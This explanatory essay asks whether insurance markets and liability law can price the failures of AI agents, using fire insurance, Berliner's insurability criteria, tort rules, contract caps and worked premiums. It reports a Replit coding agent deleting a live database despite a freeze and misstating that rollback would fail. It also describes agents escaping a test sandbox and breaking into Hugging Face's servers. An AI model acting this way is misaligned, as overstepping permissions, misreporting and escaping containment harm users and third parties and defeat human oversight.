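# Can markets and insurance price the risks of AI agent failures?

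## The argument that capital will absorb agent failures

A small market now exists for insurance against the failures of AI agents, which are AI systems that take a goal, plan, and act through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. The insurer collects a fixed premium and promises in return to cover uncertain losses. An agent may write and run code, grant refunds, place orders or move money. Who pays for its mistakes depends on the law, any insurance in force, and the contracts among the developer (which builds the agent product), the deployer (which puts it to work) and the model provider (which supplies the underlying model). Some founders, insurers and economists expect these arrangements to absorb agent failures much as they absorb fires and car crashes, and to push the technology towards safety. Critics think the losses may be too new, too large or too unevenly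 spread for that.

One early agent failure was small enough to trace. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that a freeze on all changes was in force and that Lemkin's instructions required human approval before the agent acted. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly said a rollback would not work, and he recovered the data himself.

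Lemkin bore most of the loss, in time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025), but a post by Masad that NDTV quoted doesn't give the amount. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* reports that Lemkin spent $607.70 on additional charges, which suggests the refund's scale. Replit also paid for its engineers' repairs. Press coverage of the incident mentions a refund but no insurance claim.

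Lemkin probably could not have recovered much more under the contract if the data had been permanently lost. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms of service, recorded Replit's consumer terms in 2026. Those terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or the customer's last six months of fees, whichever is greater. The terms in force in July 2025 may have differed, but such caps are common in the industry.

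An optimist would find much of this encouraging. The loss was modest, the supplier made some amends, and within days Masad announced an automatic separation between the databases developers experiment on and those customers rely on. A sceptic would answer that the pressure on Replit came from a customer with a large online following, and that a less visible customer with a broken backup could have claimed perhaps a few hundred dollars.

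### The argument in five premises

The fullest case that capital will absorb much larger failures comes from people connected with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance and certification for AI agents. Its founders made the case in the 2025 essay *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Two of them made it again with the policy researcher Cristian Trout in the opinion piece *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the longest version and includes contributions from people at insurers, brokers, universities and AI laboratories, though only Trout vouches for every claim in it.

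1. When an agent fails, the failure costs someone money, or does an injury that a court can express in money.
2. The law or a contract assigns that cost to an identifiable party.
3. That party, or an insurer acting for it, can estimate beforehand how likely such costs are and how large.
4. The party can then hold the cost itself, pool it with the costs of others, or pay someone with more capital to take it.
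5. Whoever takes the cost charges more for a dangerous agent than for a safe one, so developers and deployers save money by making agents safer.

If all five premises hold, agent failures become an ordinary business expense, and nobody in government needs to know in detail how to build a safe agent. The premises also depend on one another. If the second fails and a firm never has to pay for the harm it does, the firm has no reason to buy insurance, so premiums can't discipline it. The fifth premise is stronger than the third. An insurer with a good estimate for the average coding agent can stay solvent, but it can't reward safety until it can tell one coding agent from another.

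Some of this has already happened with copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims, and within months companies from OpenAI to Adobe were making similar promises, as Trout and colleagues recount in the opinion piece. Smaller vendors could not credibly do the same from their own funds, so they bought insurance, which insurers would sell them only if they adopted certain safeguards. Perhaps the best part of the case is that insurers have more reason than auditors to assess AI systems carefully, because an insurer who passes a bad system pays the claims, while an auditor usually loses only some reputation. More than 500 firms in the United Kingdom offer to test or audit AI systems, by one estimate that Trout and colleagues cite in the 2026 report.

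Demand also looks strong, at least in one survey. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people who decide or influence corporate insurance purchases in six countries. It was written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. More than 90 percent of respondents said their firms needed cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. But people don't always buy what they tell a survey they would, and more than 60 percent of the medium and large firms in the sample believed their existing policies already covered these risks.

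Founders of other startups have been less uniformly enthusiastic. Konrad (2025) asked them for their views when AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million of funding. Their answers, reported in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, ranged from optimism to complaints of a "new racket".

AIUC also estimates that about $200 billion of American output over ten years is at stake, but this figure deserves little weight because AIUC assumed the size of insurance's effect, which is the quantity that needed estimating. It started from an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US output by 5.4 percent over the decade, or $1.97 trillion on AIUC's baseline. It then scaled that gain using the Fund's index of countries' readiness for AI, on which the United States scores 0.77. AIUC assumed that a poor insurance market would lower the score to 0.71 and a good one would raise it to 0.79.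 The difference of 0.08, divided by 0.77 and multiplied by $1.97 trillion, is $205 billion.

Two recurring objections appear in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The first is that one fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of firms at once, and that the total could exceed what private insurers and reinsurers will cover. The second is that contracts shift losses from the richest firms to small deployers and consumers, who often have no insurance and no one to claim against.

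The optimists concede much of the objection about catastrophic losses. The 2026 report forecasts coverage "reaching the billions" for individual enterprises by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. It forecasts almost no private coverage for the very largest disasters.

### What an insurer does, in the case of fire

The optimists' favourite example is fire insurance. Philadelphia in the 1700s was full of closely packed wooden houses, and in 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders). Trout and colleagues credit it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment.

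In an imaginary town of 1,000 houses, each house is worth $300,000 and has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year. The expected loss, which is the probability of each possible loss times its size, added up over all possible losses, is $300 per house per year. An insurer might charge $420. The extra $120, called the loading, covers expenses, profit and the capital the insurer holds against bad years. Most owners will gladly pay $420 to avoid a small chance of ruin.

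The insurer expects one fire a year, but the number will vary. If fires are independent, about 37 percent of years will have none and about 2 percent will have four or more. Four fires cost $1.2 million against premiums of $420,000, and the insurer's capital has to cover the difference. Losses are more predictable in a larger pool. With 100,000 such houses, the insurer expects 100 fires, and the number typically varies by only about ten in either direction, so a bad year costs perhaps a fifth more than an average one. Pooling therefore lets an insurer carry a risk at lower cost than any single owner can.

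If the original 1,000 houses instead stood in one wooden terrace, either all of them would burn or none would. The expected loss would still be $300 a house, but the insurer would pay nothing in almost every year and then owe $300 million in one night. Insurers call the chance of such rare, very large losses tail risk. They use the term accumulation risk when one cause can produce claims on many policies at once. Agents that run on the same underlying model may be more like the terraced houses than the scattered ones, in that many could fail together.

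Most of the remaining terms can also be explained with the same house example. If the owner agrees to pay the first $5,000 of any damage, that amount is the retention. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Damage to the owner's house is a first-party loss. If sparks set fire to the neighbour's roof and the neighbour sues, that is a third-party loss, and the owner needs liability cover for it. An exclusion removes a stated kind of loss from the policy, such as a fire the owner sets on purpose.

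Moral hazard and adverse selection can both undermine this arrangement. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. An insured homeowner might stop having the chimney swept, and an insured deployer might let an agent write directly to the live database. Adverse selection begins when the insurer charges everyone the average price. Owners of timber houses find it a bargain and sign up, while owners of brick houses find it expensive and leave. The pool becomes riskier, so the insurer has to keep raising the price. Jia and colleagues saw a hint of this in their survey, where the firms that used generative AI most often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, wanted insurance more than others did. Heavy users ought to want more insurance anyway, but their demand becomes adverse selection if the insurer cannot see the heavy use or the poor record and charge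 for it.

### From the firm to the state

An insurer is one of several parties that absorb a firm's losses. The firm, and therefore its owners, bears the first losses, up to its retention. The insurer pays for losses above that, up to the policy's limit. Large companies stack policies from several insurers, each starting where the one below stops, in what the industry calls a coverage tower.

Insurers buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. The wooden terrace's insurer might keep the first $20 million of a fire loss and pay a reinsurer to take the next $280 million. The reinsurer can take this risk because it also covers storms in Japan and shipwrecks in the Atlantic, and these losses don't tend to happen together. Investors in the capital markets can take a further share of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds. They put up money in advance and collect interest. If the disaster defined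 in the contract happens, their money goes to pay claims and they lose it. Finally, the state may pay, either through a government backstop, which is a public promise to cover losses above a set level, or through relief improvised after the event.

Trout and colleagues roughly estimate how large an AI catastrophe the private insurance market could cover. They think losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the market without exceeding its capacity, and they expect virtually no private cover for catastrophes above $50 billion. For comparison, they put American losses at tens of billions of dollars from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world, about $150 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, and $20 trillion from COVID-19. These are loose estimates, and the $50 billion limit is a judgment about how much capital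 insurers would commit.

Insurance and reinsurance transfer losses but do not reduce them, and each transfer requires someone willing to take on the risk. If reinsurers decline to cover AI losses, insurers have to hold more capital against them or stop covering them. If insurers stop, the firm bears the losses until it runs out of money, and whoever was harmed bears the rest.

### Berliner's nine criteria

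The usual tool for judging whether a risk can enter this chain is a checklist of nine criteria, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982 in *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Five are actuarial and concern how losses behave, two concern the market, and two concern society. Jia and colleagues applied all nine to generative AI in 2025.

| Criterion | What insurability requires | What Jia and colleagues found for generative AI |
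|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses occur by chance, with a frequency that insurers can identify | Hard to judge where nobody systematically validates the system's output |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case stays within insurers' means | Failures in health care or finance could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | The typical incident is moderate in size | Regulatory fines and large-scale misinformation could make it unusually high |
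| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to measure, across a large pool of similar risks | Little history and very varied uses, though frequency should suffice in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The buyer does not know far more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to verify both the systems and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses and costs, and buyers can still afford them | Uncertainty raises the loading, which presses hardest on small firms |
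| Acceptable limits | Buyers find the maximum payment sufficient | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unwelcome to policymakers |
| Legal permissibility | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are all still changing |

The harshest of the report's three grades means that a risk violates insurability under traditional insurance models, and only actuarial criteria receive it. In their summary, Jia and colleagues single out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. (One passage in CSIS's retelling replaces average loss with loss frequency.) They call the grading "inherently subjective" and offer it as a basis for discussion. They conclude that these risks can be insured with new kinds of product and new methods of assessment, which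 insurers would like to be true.

Some of the three problems are harder to solve than others. In theory, an insurer can deal with the maximum possible loss on a single policy by setting a low limit. But this creates a problem under another criterion in the table, acceptable limits, because the firm must bear all losses above the limit. A low limit also doesn't prevent a thousand policies from paying out on the same day.

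Average loss is hard to assess because it depends heavily on which losses are averaged together. CSIS gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada lost over a chatbot's invented refund policy, to the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement, and attributes all these losses to systems that confidently generate false content. But the examples in between include a $25 million fraud in which criminals used a deepfake of a company's executives, and the copyright settlement was not about false content. No insurer would put these in one pool. If they were sorted into fraud, copyright and customer service, the spread within each group would be narrower, although probably still wide. The same objection applies, less strongly, to grading "generative AI" as a single risk. Jia and colleagues themselves find traditional AI, which makes predictions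 or classifications within a narrow task, relatively insurable, and Trout and colleagues stress in their 2026 report that insuring a startup's internal coding agent is very different from insuring a voice agent that gives the public financial advice.

CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental problem, because the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what they are covering. In the Geneva report, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine explains why the asymmetry is worse for AI than in cyber insurance. An underwriter can often judge a company's defences against hackers from publicly available data, but the company's AI systems are internal, and many of their faults come from the product itself rather than from an outside attacker. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re is more hopeful in the same report. He thinks an insurer need not understand a model's inner workings,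 provided it can test how well the application performs.

AIUC compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are noisy and that the incident index lumps together very different events. They also think the worst incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This combination is awkward for insurers, because the frequent small losses that are easy to insure are becoming rarer relative to use while the rare large ones grow.

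A loss like Lemkin's fits Berliner's criteria fairly well. The cost of rebuilding the records limits the loss, nobody outside the contract is harmed, and accidents with coding agents are likely to be common enough for insurers to count. An insurer would most need to know whether the agent could reach the live database, which an underwriter can check before quoting a price.

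## How legal liability turns a failure into a cost

A liability insurer pays what its policyholder legally owes to others, and usually the cost of fighting their claims, so premiums leave out harm that nobody has to pay for. Suppose the agents at a group of firms do $10 million of harm to outsiders each year, and the law lets the victims recover $3 million of it. The firms' premiums will reflect the $3 million, plus legal costs and the loading, however well the insurer understands the agents. The victims bear the other $7 million, which gives the firms no reason to take more care. The optimists' case therefore depends on the law first making firms liable for much of the harm their agents do.

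### Why making firms pay can make them careful

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. He favoured putting liability on whoever can reduce that sum most cheaply, whom he called the cheapest cost avoider.

Suppose an online grocer has an agent that answers questions about allergens, and its wrong answers cause $100,000 of injury in an average year. If the agent checks each answer against the product database, at a cost of $40,000 a year, the injuries fall to $30,000. If an employee also reviews each answer, for another $50,000 a year, they fall to $10,000. A grocer that pays for every injury will buy the database check, which prevents $70,000 of injury, but not the employee review, which costs more than the $20,000 of injury it prevents. This choice also minimises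 Calabresi's sum of accident and prevention costs. A grocer that pays for no injuries has no financial reason to buy either safeguard, apart from protecting its reputation.

Whether lawsuits or regulation control risk better depends on the activity. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two on four considerations. Liability works better when firms know more than regulators about the risks and precautions, and it tends to be cheaper to run because courts act only after someone has been harmed. The case for regulation is stronger when firms could not pay for the harm they might do, or might escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Shavell concluded that most serious risks call for some of both.

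For ordinary agents, liability has an advantage over regulation because a deployer knows which tools its agent can use and what a mistake would cost, and a regulator mostly doesn't. But harm can be hard to trace, and a victim who can't show what the agent did, or whose agent did it, may have no case. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes thin audit trails and behaviour that can differ from one run to the next.

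### Four liability rules and one burst pipe

Suppose a property manager lets an agent control a building's heating. Over a freezing weekend the agent turns off the boiler to save fuel, a pipe bursts, and the shop downstairs suffers $80,000 of water damage. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies four kinds of American liability that AI systems are likely to trigger, and the shopkeeper would have to prove something different under each.

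| Rule | Who might pay | What the shopkeeper must prove | What an insurer must estimate, besides the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The property manager, perhaps the developer | Someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm | How often the agent fails, and how often a court would find carelessness |
| Products liability | The developer or another commercial seller | The agent had a defect in its design, manufacture or warnings | How often the agent fails, and whether a court would call it a defective product |
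| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carried on the activity | The activity was unusual and very risky even with reasonable care | How often the agent fails |
| Employer-style responsibility (*respondeat superior*) | The property manager, in the employer's place | The agent, within its assigned work, did what would be a legal wrong in an employee | How often the agent falls below the standard for a human worker |

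Under negligence law, a court might reason much as the grocer did. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. A minimum temperature setting costs almost nothing, so a manager who left it out would probably be held liable. The shopkeeper would probably bear the $80,000 if the manager had set and tested a minimum and a freak failure happened anyway.

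Shavell pointed out a weakness of the negligence rule in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much of the activity it does. This matters more with agents, because a firm can copy them cheaply. Ten thousand carefully run agents will do about a hundred times as much residual harm as one hundred, and their owner would pay for all of it under strict liability but none of it under negligence. Strict liability is also easier for an insurer to price, since the insurer needn't predict whether a jury will find the owner careless. But it raises the premium, and American courts usually apply it to activities far more dangerous than running a heating agent, such as blasting and handling toxic chemicals. Weil and colleagues recommend it for only a subset of AI harms.

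Products liability has a more basic problem because American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, so it would not cover the deletion of Lemkin's business database.

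Weil and colleagues think courts could plausibly extend employers' responsibility for their employees to cover AI agents. Li goes further and considers it beyond serious dispute that an agent is a tool whose acts the law attributes to its owner. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, are much less confident. In their example, a user tells an agent to write a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user gave an innocent instruction, and the developer can point to the tool's many lawful uses.

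Under most rules, a victim has to show carelessness or a defect before an agent's owner must pay, even though Li is right that the agent itself will never be the defendant. Mukherjee and Chang chose a hard example, since copyright law requires a deliberate act of copying. In a negligence case, a court could blame the user for launching agents without limits on what they could do. Still, their worry about foreseeability applies widely, because the less an owner could have predicted what an agent would do, the harder it is to call the owner careless.

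California has closed off one version of this defence. Since January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The prohibition is narrow, as the law firm Baker Botts says. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and offer evidence that somebody else was at fault. In the burst pipe case, the manager could no longer blame the agent but could still blame the developer.

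Sometimes both the software vendor and the firm using its software will have to defend themselves. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal court in California let the case proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. ("Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts for another, and refers to the company.) Li notes that the employers could be directly liable too, and that the case was certified as a nationwide collective action in May 2025. An insurer of either kind of firm therefore has to price claims over the same software.

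### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights, applied within the week and then spent months emailing the airline, which refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon.

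The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an inaccurate statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. He found that the airline owed the claimant a duty of care as its customer. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found the customer's reliance reasonable, because a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

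Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid $979.48. The $650.88 difference, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, came to $812.02.

The Air Canada case is weaker evidence that companies are legally responsible for their AI systems than people often suggest, because the airline defended itself so poorly.

The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers found carelessness without evidence of how it was built or tested. The airline also relied on the terms of its tariff without producing them, and he held that it had not proved a contractual defence. A company with test records and well-drafted terms might win on similar facts. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

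The small award also illustrates Shavell's point about thinly spread harm. If the chatbot had given the same answer to 1,000 passengers and each had lost $650, they would have lost $650,000 in total. Without a class action, each passenger would have had to pursue the airline separately, and most people would not spend months on a $650 claim.

### Down the contract chain

When the parties have a contract, its terms can matter more than any of these rules. Suppose a retailer pays a developer $60,000 a year for a customer-service agent that runs on another company's model. After a model update, the agent gives customers dangerous advice about how to use a product. Injured customers recover $1.5 million from the retailer, which spends another $500,000 on a recall and repairs to its systems.

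The retailer seeks compensation from the developer. Their contract caps the developer's total liability at twelve months of fees, so the retailer can recover at most $60,000, and only if it can show a breach. The developer seeks compensation in turn from the model provider, which supplies the model "as is" and disclaims any promise that its output will be accurate. If the disclaimer holds, the developer recovers nothing. Even if the retailer recovers the full $60,000, it bears $1.94 million of the $2 million loss, or 97 percent. The developer bears the other 3 percent, and the firm whose update caused the failure bears none.

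Vendors have a reasonable argument for such terms. A model provider can't see what every customer does with its model, and the retailer chose to let an agent give safety advice. Without caps, the provider would have to charge everyone for the risks of its most reckless customers. Large customers can also negotiate higher caps or promises to cover particular claims, like those Microsoft and others have made for copyright. But if only the provider could have caught the faulty update, the contract has moved the cost away from the provider, which was Calabresi's cheapest cost avoider.

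An insurer that pays the retailer's claim can normally pursue whoever caused the loss, but it acquires only the retailer's rights, so the same $60,000 cap applies. The retailer's premium may rise, while the model provider's costs stay the same.

The caps bind only the parties to the contract, so an injured customer who never agreed to the developer's terms can sue the developer directly. Many American courts also refuse to enforce caps in cases of fraud or gross negligence. Developers often protect themselves from outsiders' suits with an indemnity clause, which requires the deployer to reimburse them for claims arising from its use of the product, but they can recover only as much as the deployer is able to pay.

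### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment that was supposed to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so no customer contract capped or disclaimed OpenAI's liability to it. According to the state complaint described in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), the break-in lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

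A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the first lawsuit in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the group relies on California's anti-hacking law, cites the new ban on blaming the AI, and seeks a court order against further unauthorised access. The group seeks no damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

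California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or comfort. The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

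Much of the state's case rests on foreseeability. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state's main evidence is that OpenAI, according to the complaint, told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times. The state's theory is that a company can predict that some agent will enter some system, and that this is enough to make the attack foreseeable even if the company can't predict which system an agent will enter next.

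OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major lab knows about the problem, a lab can hardly call the harm unforeseeable. The reply would help OpenAI more in arguing that it took reasonable care, if its safeguards matched those of its competitors, although following industry custom is not a complete defence in American law.

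The cost to OpenAI depends on how a court counts violations. At $2,500 each, eighty violations would come to $200,000, while one for each of a million misled users would come to $2.5 billion. Insurers are likely to pay little of this in either case. California's Insurance Code forbids insurance for fines, penalties or restitution in unfair-competition suits that the attorney general brings. Nuisance payments may be uninsurable too. In 2022 a California appeals court held that insurers owed the food company ConAgra nothing towards its payments in a lead-paint nuisance case, because its corporate predecessor had promoted the paint knowing that it was harmful. Stronger proof that OpenAI knew of the danger would therefore weaken any insurance claim. The suit may still make OpenAI more careful, but through payments from its own funds and a court order rather than through insurance premiums.

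California gives a defendant 30 days from service to respond to a complaint, so in early December 2026 the case had barely begun, and the theory of foreseeable harm remained untested.

### When the law is uncertain, so is the price

Insurers cope less well with uncertainty about the law than with uncertainty about which policyholder will have an accident, because one ruling can change the cost of every policy at once.

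Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1 in 100 chance per year of an agent failure that does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 per firm. If courts apply negligence, victims might win 30 percent of the time, making the expected claim $3,000 per firm. If courts apply strict liability, victims might win 90 percent of the time, and the expected claim rises to $9,000. An insurer that thinks the two rules are equally likely would charge each firm $6,000 before any loading. It would collect $6 million but owe either about $3 million or about $9 million. Selling more policies would increase the possible shortfall proportionally.

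The insurer needs $3 million of capital to cover the unfavourable ruling. If investors want a 10 percent annual return on that capital, it adds a tolerable $300 to each premium. But if claims can arrive for ten years after a policy ends, a ruling could affect ten years' worth of policies. The insurer then needs about $30 million, which adds $3,000 to each premium, one and a half times the expected claims per policy.

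Something like this happened in the United States in the mid-1980s, although economists still disagree about how much of it was due to the law. General liability premiums rose from about $6.5 billion in 1984 to about $20 billion in 1987. Some buyers could not get cover at any price. Nurse-midwives lost their group policy, and day-care centres and town governments struggled to replace theirs. Insurers that stayed in the market lowered limits, raised deductibles and added exclusions, especially for pollution.

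George Priest, a law professor at Yale, blamed the courts for the insurance crisis in *The Current Insurance Crisis and Modern Tort Law* (1987). Judges had been making it easier for injured people to recover damages from companies, which in effect forced companies to insure their customers. In Priest's account, this widened the differences in risk among firms in the same insurance pool. Low-risk firms left to insure themselves, and the pools unravelled through adverse selection.

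Others pointed to interest rates. Insurers invest premiums until claims fall due, so they can charge less when rates are high. At 14 percent, roughly the rate on five-year government bonds in 1981, an insurer needs 52 cents today to pay a dollar in five years. At 7 percent, roughly the rate in 1986, it needs 71 cents. The fall in rates would justify a price rise of about 37 percent, far short of a tripling.

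The economist Ralph Winter emphasised insurers' shortage of capital. Years of low prices and unexpectedly large claims had drained their reserves, and raising new money from investors was slow and expensive, so they sold less cover at higher prices until profits had rebuilt their capital. California and other states also suspected collusion, and in 1988 they sued insurers and reinsurers, alleging that they had conspired to restrict what policies covered. The Supreme Court let much of the case go forward in 1993, and the parties later settled. Because the allegations mostly concerned policy terms, collusion would explain the missing cover better than the higher prices.

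Winter's explanation fits the timing best. Tort law had been expanding since the 1960s, too gradually to cause a sudden crisis by itself, and the market eased after 1987 without a comparable reversal in the courts. But legal uncertainty still helps determine which business insurers drop, because an insurer short of capital has good reason to drop the business whose future claims it can predict least.

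When an AI agent causes a deleted database or a flooded shop, the damage comes to light within days, so fewer years of policies depend on any one ruling than with the asbestos and pollution that frightened insurers in the 1980s. Discrimination by a hiring system might take much longer to notice. But the liability rule for agents is at least as unsettled as the rules were then. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida pleaded negligence, strict liability and public nuisance together when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. Lawyers often plead alternative theories, but an insurer has to set one price that covers them all. Trout and colleagues want government to reduce legal uncertainty, among other things.

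### Bills before Congress

Congress could settle some of this, and members have proposed opposite ways of doing so. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers, called model providers here, liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The shopkeeper with the burst pipe could then seek damages from the model provider, regardless of what the property manager had signed. The act would not help a customer like Lemkin, who is not a third party. As of December 4, 2026, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer.

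The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. It would also restrict developers' use of contracts to limit their liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish specified information about their models.

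The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. An insurer writing a one-year policy in December 2026 therefore has to price it mostly on existing state law, even though that law could change before the claims come in.

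## How an underwriter prices an AI agent

An underwriter decides for an insurer whether to cover an applicant and at what price. To price an AI agent, the underwriter has to estimate not only how the law will apply but also how much work the agent does, how often it fails and how much each failure costs. For houses and cars, these numbers can come from decades of claims, but there are very few claims for agents, and most of those involve agents weaker than the ones applicants use now.

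### A worked premium

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to answer customers, grant refunds and order stock. The agent makes 50 mistakes a year that cost $400 each on average, mostly refunds it should have refused. It also has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, perhaps by exposing every customer's records. The mistakes cost $20,000 in an average year and the rare loss adds $10,000, so the expected loss is $30,000. If the chance of the rare loss is 1 percent instead, the rare loss adds $100,000 and the expected loss is $120,000.

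The insurer then adds the loading. Suppose it covers 100 such retailers, whose agents fail independently, and holds enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200, a common regulatory standard. If each retailer has a 0.1 percent chance of a large loss, the insurer must be able to pay for one large loss in a year plus $2 million of small mistakes, or $12 million in total. Premiums supply $3 million of this, and investors put up the other $9 million. If investors want a 10 percent return, their capital costs $9,000 per policy. If the chance is 1 percent, the insurer must be able to pay for four large losses in a year, and the capital costs $30,000 per policy. Commissions and other expenses take a quarter of each premium.

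| | 0.1 percent chance of the large loss | 1 percent chance of the large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Small mistakes | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Large loss | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of capital | $9,000 | $30,000 |
| Expenses | $13,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium | $52,000 | $200,000 |

The retailer could save money by paying for the small mistakes itself. With a retention of $5,000 per loss, the premium falls to about $25,000 at the lower chance and $173,000 at the higher one. But the higher premium is now almost seven times the lower one, up from about four times, because the retention removes the part of the risk that the underwriter can estimate well.

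In their 2026 report, Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for pricing an agent:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. If the retailer's agent handles 100,000 conversations a year and makes a $400 mistake in one out of every 2,000, the expected loss is the same $20,000 as before. Exposure is the amount of work the agent does. Insurers usually approximate it by revenue or headcount, but one retailer may use an agent for every order while another of the same size uses one to summarise documents. Trout and colleagues would rather measure use directly, for example by counting calls to the underlying model.

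The other terms in the numerator adjust the expected loss up or down. An agent that only recommends refunds might get a factor below one, and an agent in financial services a factor above one. Trout and colleagues think the loading for accumulation risk is the most uncertain term, although they consider that risk low or manageable for now.

An underwriter who applied the formula mechanically could make at least two mistakes. The first is to give a discount for safeguards that were already switched on when the insurer measured the agent's error rate, which counts them twice. The second is to misjudge how much capital a single policy needs, because the formula has no separate term for its tail risk. An agent that makes 75 small mistakes a year and never a large one has the same $30,000 expected loss as the retailer's agent, but needs hardly any capital behind it.

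### How little a clean record shows

Suppose the insurer covers its 100 retailers for three years and sees no large loss. If each retailer's annual chance of a large loss is *p*, the probability of 300 clean policy-years is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 1 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the clean record therefore rules out only values of *p* above about 1 percent. This is an example of the statisticians' "rule of three," which puts the upper limit on an event's probability at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without one.

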